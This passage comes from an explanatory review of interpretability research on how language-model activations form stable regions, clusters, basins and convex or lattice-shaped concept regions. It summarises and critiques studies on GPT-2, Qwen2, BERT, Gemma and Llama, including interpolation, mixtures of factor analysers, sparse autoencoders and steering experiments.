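$$\left(\frac{x}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{r_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

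where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture. If $p = 2$, the border is an ellipse and the model doesn't favour the pure directions over their mixtures. If $p$ is larger, mixtures have to go further to leave the plateau.

In Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for directions that represent concepts, such as gender or a particular language, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations. The five other models also had values above 2 for concept directions. The preference is consistent but small, since at $p = 2.42$ an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than a pure push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might instead arise because real activations lie on a manifold and later layers push nearby points back onto it.

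### How the layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large form gradually across layers rather than in any single one. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little and sharpens the border between them, so how pronounced they are depends mainly on the number of layers between the altered activation and the measurement.

An invented example shows how small effects can add up to a jump. Let $s$ be the fraction of the distance from $A$ to $B$ that an activation has moved, and let each layer replace $s$ with $3s^2 - 2s^3$. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point between 0 and 1 towards the nearer of those two ends. A point at 0.2 moves to 0.10 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.003 after three. The slopes of successive layers multiply at the midpoint, so the slope there grows from 1.5 after one layer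 to about 58 after ten.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also froze parts of the model by holding their outputs at the average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect on the plateaus, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed them completely. The plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the step that rescales each activation. This version was adapted from a model with LayerNorm, though, so the feed-forward blocks may have taken over part of LayerNorm's role.

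### Stable regions and polytopes

An older method divides activation space according to how a network computes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the first layer, the points at which a neuron switches on or off form a hyperplane. The switching surfaces of later neurons are made of flat pieces and bend where they meet those of earlier neurons. Together, these surfaces cut the space into flat-sided cells called polytopes. No neuron switches inside a cell, so for every input $x$ in the cell the network computes $Mx + c$, with the same matrix $M$ and vector $c$. Such a network is called piecewise linear.

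In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of meaning in a network. They predicted that polytope borders would be denser between inputs with different meanings. To test this, they counted the neurons that were on for only one of two activations and divided by the distance between the activations. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, borders were slightly denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

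They also predicted that the network's answer would change mainly where borders were dense, but this was only partly right. When they scaled an activation up, the answer often changed where borders were sparse. They were unsure whether the extra detail of polytopes is worth the difficulty of working with them.

The output hardly changes inside a stable region, whereas inside a polytope it can change a great deal, as long as it changes at a constant rate. Stable regions also seem to be much larger than polytopes. Each neuron in Qwen2-0.5B has a gate, a number that controls how much the neuron contributes. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates whose sign differed between the two ends of a path and typically found hundreds or thousands, although the output made only one jump.

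This count understates the number of borders because it covers only the last layer, which has 4,864 of the model's roughly 117,000 gates, and misses any gate that switched and then switched back. The comparison is also only approximate, because Qwen2's gates change smoothly and the model therefore has no exact polytopes.

The two kinds of border may still be related. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that in most layers of GPT-2 Large, neurons changed sign more often per unit of distance at the jump than elsewhere on the path. This did not happen for a pair of prompts with a smooth curve. The border of a stable region may therefore be a place where many neurons change sign within a short distance.

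### Whether the regions correspond to meanings

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions match semantic distinctions. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the regions exist.

One problem is that the prompts in their six example pairs differ only in the last token. After a single layer, the activation there probably represents mostly the word itself and little of the sentence before it. The words "her" and "him" are close in meaning but still produce a jump, probably because of grammar, since the model's top prediction is "mom" after "call her" and a full stop after "call him".

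In the larger sample, pairs with the smoothest curves also consistently shared their last token, while pairs with the sharpest jumps had different ones. For example, one smooth pair has a passage ending in "And when the" and another ending in "how much I am in the", which have almost nothing in common except "the". This result is better evidence that the regions after the first layer depend on the current word than that they are semantic, though Janiak and colleagues count it as support for semantic regions.

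Dividing by $d(1)$ also hides how far the output moved. If the distance rises steadily from 0 to 1 for one pair and from 0 to 100 for another, both produce the same straight line. The output barely changed for the first pair, so it may lie in one stable region, but the second pair crossed no stable region. Janiak and colleagues treat a straight curve as a sign that similar prompts share a region, but in an untrained model they treat it as a sign that there are no regions. Telling these cases apart requires the original distances.

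A region defined by the model's output will tend to group prompts by what comes next, even when their meanings differ. "Two plus two is" and "The number of legs on a dog is" should both lead to "four", while "I am thirty years" and "My age is" mean much the same but need different next words. In the larger Qwen2 models, pairs of similar prompts and pairs of dissimilar prompts behaved more alike. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts. If so, stable regions in the best models may be too narrow to cover a whole category of meaning.

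An artificial language lets researchers test regions against known categories. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on a language in which a word from category M always precedes one from category N, and a word from P always precedes one from Q. They averaged the input vectors of the 50 words in M and of the 50 in P, then fed the models points on the line between the two averages, where no word lay. Within a few hundred training steps, the models predicted words from N at points closer to M's average and words from Q at points closer to P's, so the categories also divided the space between words.

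This didn't last in the largest model. After much longer training, it had memorised its examples, and even the exact centre of M no longer led to words from N, though real words from M mostly still did. A model can therefore handle the words in a category correctly without having a region for it. But the experiment cannot separate meaning from prediction, because the words of each category have nothing in common except what comes before or after them.

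### Middle layers

Few studies have examined stable regions beyond the earliest layers. When Janiak and colleagues altered activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results also held when they altered activations at layers 5, 10 and 20. Heimersheim co-wrote both studies and all three on GPT-2, so the studies are not fully independent replications.

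*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from middle layers. The researchers moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B around circles centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the resulting activations moved a few layers later. The layers in between draw nearby activations together where this movement is slow and pull them apart where it is fast. The paper calls the slow areas basins.

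A path between two real activations usually crossed a barrier, where the output changed quickly, between two basins, where it barely changed. Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones usually shared a basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. A single layer produced no such difference, which fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus build up gradually.

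Some of these basins correspond to a whole language rather than a single word. Finlayson and colleagues varied activations in Llama along the directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek, and found one basin for each language. They used these basins to improve steering. The usual method adds the same vector to every English activation to make the model continue in Chinese. Their method adjusts the vector's length for each activation, so that the result lands in the middle of the Chinese basin. On web text, this raised the share of Chinese tokens to 77.9%, from 74.8% with the best fixed length. Choosing the ideal length for every activation would have given 82.4%. The basins therefore help to predict what the model will do, but most of the steering effect comes from the vector's direction.

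A refusal experiment is closer to a test of meaning. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its answer into a basin associated with refusing requests. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the following tokens also fell in the refusal basin, even though they came from many different words. The paper illustrates this with only a few prompts.

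The number of regions depends on how they are measured, so two English activations can lie in the same region by one measurement and in different regions by another. English has a single basin along the language directions, but the random activations that Finlayson and colleagues drew mostly from English text were usually separated by barriers.

The interpolation test could also be applied to true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the closing full stop, so every statement has the same last token. After the first layer, the path between any two of these activations should therefore be smooth. In a middle layer, where truth probes work, interpolation would show whether the model's classification of a statement as true or false changes gradually or jumps. Finlayson and colleagues leave such cases open, but they suspect that activations for one token in slightly different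 contexts may lie on a low-dimensional manifold, which would make the picture more complicated than a set of separate basins.

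## Clusters of activations with local directions of variation

Interpolation locates a region's border by tracking how the model's output changes. Researchers can also look for regions using only the positions of activations, without labels or interventions. They look for places where activations from real text cluster, then check what the texts in each cluster have in common. But a clustering method will usually return clusters even if the activations form one continuous cloud.

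### Word senses in BERT

Early work of this kind studied words with several meanings in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words and uses the text on both sides of a token, so its vector for "bank" can depend on "river" anywhere in the sentence.

In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues identified a word's sense by finding the most similar vector among labelled examples of the same word and copying its label. On one standard test, this method scored 76.1 out of 100 with BERT and 67.6 with ELMo, compared with 54.8 for always choosing the word's most common sense. In a plot of vectors for "bank", some senses formed clear clusters with BERT but not with the other models. The clusters were not round, which is a problem for methods that rely on distance alone.

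Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted the vectors for "die" in sentences from Wikipedia and saw separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the vectors also varied with the number of people dying. But giving each new word the sense whose average vector was nearest scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, which is a smaller gain than the clear clusters in the plot suggest.

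The plots are weak evidence. One team used t-SNE for "bank" and the other used UMAP for "die". Both methods project high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which all the points are almost equally far apart, yet the t-SNE plot shows two distinct clusters. In another example, one badly placed point makes a dataset with two obvious clusters look like a shapeless blob. UMAP can mislead in similar ways.

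Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, tested for clusters with a linear classifier rather than relying on plots. They first reduced BERT's vectors to a few principal components, so that the classifier could not succeed merely because the space had many dimensions. On held-out examples, it distinguished the two most common senses of words like "one" with 80% accuracy using 20 components and 89% using 100.

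They then ran five clustering algorithms that don't need the number of clusters set in advance. With default settings, none found distinct clusters. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best algorithm's groups matched the dictionary senses with a score of 0.457, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For "arms", one group was about weapons, and the other three were about limbs and differed mainly in mood. Yenicelik and colleagues conclude that senses occupy different regions but blend into one another without gaps.

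*What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) provides similar evidence. It measures whether each occurrence of a word is closer, on average, to other occurrences of that word than to those of the nearest other word. A substantial number were not, even for words with a single meaning. However, some words' uses are easier to split into senses than others, and *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) reports that BERT's vectors reflect this difference.

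### Scientific topics in eleven models

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, asked a similar question about whole passages. They ran abstracts of scientific papers through eleven models and saved the activation at the last token. The abstracts covered six topics (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics), which make 15 pairs. For each pair, they looked for a hyperplane that separated every abstract on one topic from every abstract on the other. The table gives results for five of the models, each at its best layer.

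| Model | Dimensions | Pairs separated perfectly | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 0 of 15 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 of 15 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 of 15 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 of 15 | 100% |

These scores come from the same abstracts used to fit the hyperplanes, so they would prove nothing if the dataset were small. But each pair has between 31,000 and 40,000 abstracts. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost none of the possible labellings of that many points, so chance can't explain the result. Saglam and colleagues left out two topics that had too few abstracts for a meaningful test.

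The improvement with model size is harder to interpret. Larger models' activations have more dimensions, and extra dimensions make it easier to separate points under any labelling, whatever the model has learned. Reducing all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions would help to distinguish this effect from differences in what the models have learned.

Physicists and biologists also use different words, so the labels may be easy to predict from the text alone. To test this, Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words in each abstract. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable with 10% of the keywords masked, but most other pairs stayed highly separable until 50–60% were masked. Their method removes words that are rare in general English, so it can miss a word that is common in one field and absent from another. A classifier that uses only the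 words, like the one Garg used to set baselines for probe scores, would be a stronger control.

Saglam and colleagues call the topics linearly separable clusters. They have shown that the topics are separable, but separability doesn't require clusters.

### A mixture of factor analysers

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into thousands of regions without using labels. Each region has a centre and a few directions of its own, along which the activations inside it vary most.

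Their building block is the factor analyser, an old statistical model of a cloud of points. It treats each point as

$$x = \mu + Wz + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu$ is the centroid, and each column of $W$ is a direction in which the cloud is stretched. The vector $z$ has one number for each of these directions, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The term $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each coordinate, with variances given by the diagonal matrix $\Psi$. The covariance of the cloud is therefore $WW^\top + \Psi$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, while a $W$ with ten columns has only 40,960.

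A mixture of factor analysers combines $K$ such clouds. Region $k$ has its own centroid $\mu_k$, its own directions $W_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, which is the share of activations the model expects from it. All regions share the same noise variances. The density at a point $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell-shaped density with the given centre and covariance. Shafran and colleagues chose the starting centroids with K-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its points. Gradient descent then adjusted all the parameters to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.

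To assign an activation to a region, the method uses Bayes' theorem:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi .$$

For example, suppose two regions in a plane have equal weights, a variance of 1 in every direction, and centroids at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. The point $(1.5, 0)$ has a squared distance of 2.25 from the first centroid and 6.25 from the second. The regions' densities at that point are proportional to $e^{-2.25/2}$ and $e^{-6.25/2}$, so the odds that it belongs to the first region are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of $7.4/8.4 = 0.88$.

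The probability that a point belongs to a region depends on the region's shape as well as its distance. If the second region has one local direction, $W = (2, 0)$, its variance along the horizontal axis rises from 1 to 5. The same point then has a much higher density under the second region, and its probability of belonging to the first falls to 0.58.

If the point belongs to the stretched region, the model splits it into the centroid $(4, 0)$, a local offset of $(-2, 0)$, and noise of $(-0.5, 0)$. The offset comes from the best estimate of $z$, which is −1. Shafran and colleagues describe real activations in the same way, by a region and an offset within it. Only the subspace spanned by the columns of $W_k$ is well defined, because rotating the columns among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged.

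This model can divide activations into several regions even when there are no gaps between them. Suppose activations were spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. The best single bell curve gives them an average log density of −2.48, compared with −2.30 under the true distribution. Several bell curves side by side come closer to the true value, so training would place several regions along the line.

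### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, one for each combination of model (Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B), layer (about one third or two thirds of the way through the model) and number of regions (1,000, 8,000 or 32,000). Each region had ten local directions. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public text collection.

Some regions cover a broad theme, such as films or emotions, while others contain a single word or pattern in many contexts. In the examples below, the last two columns describe the words that become more probable when the researchers move an activation towards the centroid or along individual local directions.

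| Region | Type | Towards the centroid | Along local directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres (Llama) | Broad | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy worlds; television; detectives and spies |
| "National" (Llama) | Narrow | Association, Institute, Museum | historic registers; sports leagues; committees and congresses |
| Sleep (Gemma) | Broad | apnea, deprivation, sleepless | sleep disorders; forms of the word "sleep"; waking |
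| "Developing" (Gemma) | Narrow | methodologies, rapidly | symptoms; countries; drugs |

In Gemma, mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones. In Llama, most regions were broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations cluster mainly by token in Gemma and more by meaning in Llama.

GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, assigned these labels after reading 25 typical contexts for each region. In a check of 29 regions, three people agreed with the model and with one another on every region. In a separate check, graduate and doctoral students labelled local directions and agreed much less about whether each one concerned meaning or grammar. Their average agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The typical contexts are also the ones each region fits best, so the labels provide little information about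 activations near a region's edges.

Neighbouring regions often share a theme. One neighbourhood in Llama, for example, contains separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. It found that 61% of regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, 36% with at least two, and 20% with all three. They conclude that a concept often extends over several regions.

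They report no comparable figure for three regions chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the 61% comes from themes that are common everywhere. The three percentages imply that 39% of all neighbours matched. If each neighbour had matched independently with that probability, 77% of regions would have had at least one match and only 6% would have had three. The real matches are more concentrated in certain regions, which rules out the simplest kind of chance. But a region about a very common theme might match many distant regions too, so this concentration doesn't show that closeness matters.

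Even a strong result here would not be evidence of separate clusters, because adjacent parts of a continuous cloud would also share themes if meaning changed gradually across it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main rival to this method, the sparse autoencoder, looks for directions that mean the same thing throughout activation space. It is a small network trained to compress an activation into a short list of features and rebuild it. In a common version, feature $j$ has a strength

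$$a_j = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

and the rebuilt activation is

$$\hat x = c + \sum_j a_j f_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's direction and $c$ is a fixed vector. Training adjusts $e_j$, $b_j$, $f_j$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j .$$

The second term penalises active features, so most strengths end up at exactly zero. Other versions limit the number of active features directly. Researchers name each direction by reading the passages in which its strength is highest. The autoencoders in this comparison have about 65,000 directions for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

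A sparse autoencoder can represent a passage about a film as a sum of many directions, any of which may also appear in passages about football or medicine. The mixture model represents it as one region's centroid plus an offset along that region's own directions. A concept with a curved shape needs several directions in the sparse autoencoder and several regions in the mixture model.

Shafran and colleagues judged which parts of each description made sense in context, weighting each part by its length. On average, interpretable parts made up 96% of the mixture's descriptions and 29% of the autoencoders'. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the methods were judged differently. People judged the mixture's local offsets by comparing an activation with its nearest and farthest neighbours inside the region, while a language model judged the autoencoders' directions by checking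 whether a ready-made label for each was relevant. The test used only 50 activations for each method.

The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixtures in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions were all three mixtures at Llama's layer 8 and the largest mixture at Gemma's layer 18.

K-means describes an activation by its nearest centroid, without local directions. At all four layers, a mixture with 1,000 regions rebuilt activations at least as accurately as K-means with 32,000 centroids, even though the mixture's centroids and local directions total only 11,000 vectors. Much of the variation inside a region is therefore continuous and runs along a few directions, which describe it more efficiently than many small clusters would.

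### Whether the model uses the regions

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from a public benchmark to test whether these parts play a role in the model's computation. In the first task, which concerns facts about cities, they copy selected parts of an activation from a run about one city into a run about another. If the parts represent the continent, the model's answer about the continent should change to that of the first city, and its answers about other properties should stay the same. In the second task, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the copied parts should carry the position of the right option. For the mixture, a learned mask selects which centroids and local directions to copy.

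The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2-2B. The last column is for a single factor analyser, which has local directions but no division into regions.

| Task | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | Full mixture | Centroids only | One factor analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72% | 70% | 86% | 86% | Same as full mixture |
| Language | 59% | 56% | 64% | 64% | Same as full mixture |
| Country | 56% | 53% | 60% | 59% | Same as full mixture |
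| Position of the right option | 65% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 35% |

For facts about cities, centroids alone do as well as the full mixture, so it is enough to know which region an activation is in. But the single factor analyser, which has no regions, does equally well, so the task isn't evidence that the model stores continents as separate regions.

In the multiple-choice task, accuracy falls from 80% to 39% when the mask can select only centroids, so the position of the right option must be represented mainly by variation within regions. Shafran and colleagues also argue that the regions are necessary, since a single factor analyser reaches only 35%. However, it may have failed because it had too few directions, with only 25 or 50 while the mixtures had at least 2,500 in total. PCA, which also has no regions, reaches 78%, and in Llama it does better than the mixture, with 74% against 71%.

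These tests also used much smaller mixtures than the twelve described above. Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported results for the best layer and settings. In Gemma, the score for continents ranged from 56% to 86% depending on the layer. The results show that the method can isolate information the model uses, but they don't show that the regions found in general text have the same role.

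### Steering towards a centroid

The steering experiment did use the large mixtures. Because a centroid is a position, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way toward it, rather than adding a direction as is usual with autoencoders. Janiak and colleagues used the same kind of interpolation between two real activations.

They started from the words "I think that" and tried a range of strengths for each centroid or direction. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. They kept the best-scoring strength for each centroid or direction.

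In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for autoencoder directions. In Llama it was about a third higher, although centroids did worse at layer 8. The continuations produced with centroids matched the intended concept better but were usually a little less fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did a steering method trained on labelled examples.

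Part of the advantage depends on how the researchers changed the activation. In a smaller test on Gemma, they tried both kinds of change with both kinds of vector.

| Vector | Added to the activation | Moved part of the way towards |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder direction | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Centroids did better only when the activation moved towards them, which supports the view that they work as positions. But the average activation from any set of similar passages is also a position, whether or not those passages form a cluster. Shafran and colleagues compared the centroids with differences between the average activations for labelled concepts, but they added those differences to the activation. Moving the activation towards each concept's average instead would show whether the mixture's choice of regions contributes anything.

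### Looking for gaps

A piece cut from a continuous cloud could also have a recognisable theme, similar neighbours and a centroid that works for steering, so none of these successes requires natural clusters. Other results would be harder to obtain without clusters, such as separate training runs finding the same regions, or additional regions no longer helping once every cluster has its own.

Shafran and colleagues provide a little evidence on both points by comparing three ways of choosing the starting centroids. The average distance between the final centroids was 72, 108 or 144, depending on the starting method, so the solution is not unique. This is only weak evidence against clusters, because two of the methods fitted the data less well than the third, and training can get stuck in a poor solution even when clusters exist.

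The number of regions has no obvious natural value. At layer 6 of Gemma, the reconstruction error fell from 1.10 with 1,000 regions to 0.90 with 8,000 and 0.80 with 32,000, so the gains were shrinking but had not stopped. Language could contain more than 32,000 clusters, but a continuous cloud of activations without distinct clusters would produce the same gradual improvement.

A more direct test would take new activations from two neighbouring regions and measure how far each one lies along the line between the centroids. In the earlier example, with round regions centred 4 units apart, the density halfway between them is 27% of the density at either centre. Activations spread evenly along a line would show no dip in the middle, no matter how many regions the mixture had divided them into.

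## Convex, polyhedral and curved concept shapes

Enough small bell-shaped regions can cover a cloud of activations of almost any shape, even a long curve, so dividing activation space into such regions doesn't show what shape a whole concept has. The shape affects whether activations can be safely averaged. If a concept fills a convex region, the point halfway between two examples is also an example, but if the concept lies on a circle, the halfway point may not correspond to anything.

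### Natural concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, who described human concepts as regions of a space, also proposed that *natural* concepts are convex regions. Natural concepts are roughly those that have a word in many languages and that people learn without much instruction, such as "bird" but not "bird or Tuesday". *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for expecting this. A learner who knows two examples of a convex concept can safely extend it to everything between them, and so needs only a few examples. Convex concepts also combine well, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex.

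Another reason is that people may classify things by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. A point $x$ is closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ when

$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2 < \lVert x-q\rVert^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 2(q-p)\cdot x < \lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert p\rVert^2 .$$

The squared length of $x$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ compared with a fixed number. The points closer to $p$ therefore form a half-space. With many prototypes, the region around each one is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

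A similar calculation applies to the last step of a neural network that chooses among several classes. The network computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Class A beats class B wherever the difference between their sums is positive, which is again a half-space. Each class's region in the last layer is an intersection of such half-spaces, so it is convex whatever the network has learned. The "true" side of a linear probe is a single half-space, so it is convex too. Convexity is only informative in earlier layers, where several nonlinear steps separate the activation from the network's choice.

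### Measuring convexity

Tětková and colleagues devised two scores that start from pairs of items the model assigns to the same class. For the straight-line score, they placed ten evenly spaced points between the two activations, ran each point through the remaining layers, and counted how many the model still assigned to that class. Janiak and colleagues used the same kind of path to look for stable regions, but measured how far the output moved.

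The graph score is based on routes through the activations that real data produce. Each activation is a node joined to its ten nearest neighbours, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest route between the two items. The score is the share of nodes along that route that belong to the class, so it is 0.8 if four out of five do. Two items score 1 if they are direct neighbours and 0 if no route connects them.

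A crescent-shaped region has a low straight-line score because the straight line between its tips leaves the region, but it has a high graph score because a route from neighbour to neighbour can stay inside. Two distant clumps on the same side of a flat boundary have a high straight-line score and a low graph score.

For text, Tětková and colleagues used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and about 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. RoBERTa doesn't sort posts by topic, so they trained a linear layer to predict the topic from its last activations. This layer chose the right topic 60% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on the task raised the accuracy to about 69%.

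With topics assigned at random, the graph score was about 5%. The real scores were far higher, both before and after fine-tuning. In the original model, the graph score was roughly the same in every layer, while the straight-line score rose sharply in the second half of the layers. Fine-tuning made the topics more convex, as it did for images, speech, movement data and medical images.

Part of the rise in the straight-line score is unavoidable, since that score has to reach 100% at the last layer. The graph score doesn't have to, and it stayed below 100% even after fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some topics are so closely related that the shortest route between two posts on one topic runs through posts on the other. In the original RoBERTa, topics with a high straight-line score did not tend to have a high graph score. The researchers attribute this to topics that consist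 of several disconnected pieces. Such topics may therefore be convex by only one of the two measures.

They also tested Gärdenfors's idea that convexity helps learning. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be recognised more reliably afterwards, with a correlation of 0.24 for the straight-line score and 0.22 for the graph score. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a notice from their university, states as a general rule that a model learns a task better the more convex its regions are. The correlations are too weak to support that rule, because they account for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes. The analysis also pools five kinds of data with very different numbers of classes. The number of classes affects the convexity scores and could produce some of the correlation by itself.

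*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that convexity also correlates with how well a model matches human behaviour. The models processed images, so it is an open question whether the same holds for text.

### Categories as solids

A convex region can have curved or flat sides. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), Kiho Park and colleagues treat a category such as "animal" as the set of words that belong to it and represent it as a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They also report that the hierarchy of categories appears as right angles between vectors.

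To illustrate such a right angle, suppose the vector for "animal" is $(2,0,0)$, "mammal" is $(2,3,0)$, "bird" is $(2,-1,2)$ and "fish" is $(2,-1,-2)$. Going from "animal" to "mammal" adds $(0,3,0)$, which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and the steps from "animal" to "bird" and "fish" are perpendicular to it too. The vectors for the three kinds of animal form a triangle on which every point has a first coordinate of 2, so moving from "mammal" to "bird" changes the kind of animal without changing how strongly the point represents "animal".

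The triangle itself is not evidence for this picture, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, whether or not the words have anything in common. Likewise, any four points that are not in one plane form a solid with four faces. The substantive part of the claim is the right angles. But near-right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces, so a convincing test has to compare real categories with random groups of words.

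### Combining attributes

Xiong objects to the polytopes for a different reason: a list of members doesn't show what the members share, which makes it hard to calculate the result of combining two categories. The *lattice representation hypothesis* starts from attributes instead. Each attribute has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute when $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$. That condition defines a half-space, and a concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap.

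Suppose that "can fly" means $x_1 \ge 1$ and "hunts" means $x_2 \ge 1$.

| Animal | Position | Can fly | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | (3, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon | (2, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow | (2, −1) | Yes | No |
| Lion | (−1, 2) | No | Yes |
| Cow | (−1, −1) | No | No |

Each half-space contains three of the five animals. Their overlap, the corner where both coordinates are at least 1, contains only the eagle and the falcon, so requiring both attributes gives a narrower concept. The overlap is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, because a weighted average of two numbers that are at least 1 is also at least 1. For example, the point halfway between the eagle and the falcon is $(2.5, 2.5)$, which is in the corner.

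"Flies or hunts", by contrast, is not convex. Sparrow and lion both qualify, but the point halfway between them, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has neither attribute. If natural concepts are convex, "flies or hunts" is not a natural concept.

Subtracting $(1,1)$ from every position moves both thresholds to zero without changing which animals qualify. Xiong shows that one such shift can move all the thresholds to zero if the attribute directions are linearly independent. The concept is then a flat-sided cone that starts at the origin and extends outwards without limit, unlike the polytopes of Park and colleagues, which are bounded.

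The hypothesis takes its name from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that describes each concept both by its members and by the attributes they all share. Any two concepts have a *meet*, whose members have the attributes of both, and a *join*, the narrowest concept that includes them both. A system in which every pair has a meet and a join is a lattice. Xiong proves that thresholds on directions produce a lattice, but the proof also shows that any table of objects and attributes produces one, so even random directions would. The claim about language models therefore depends on whether the half-spaces match real attributes.

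To test this, Xiong used five areas of WordNet, a database that records which English words name kinds of other things. GPT-4o listed attributes for each area and labeled the words that had them. Xiong computed each attribute's direction much as Marks and Tegmark computed their corrected mass-mean probe, and set the threshold midway between the averages for words with and without the attribute. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found, with a maximum of 100. The baseline uses the averages without correcting for scatter.

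| Area | Has the attribute: half-spaces | Baseline | Is a kind of: half-spaces | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes, so half-spaces are a reasonable approximation, though far from perfect. Half-spaces work less well for the abstract areas, where larger Llama models improved the most. A classifier given only the spelling of the words would be another useful baseline, since a name like "German shepherd dog" already indicates a lot about the animal.

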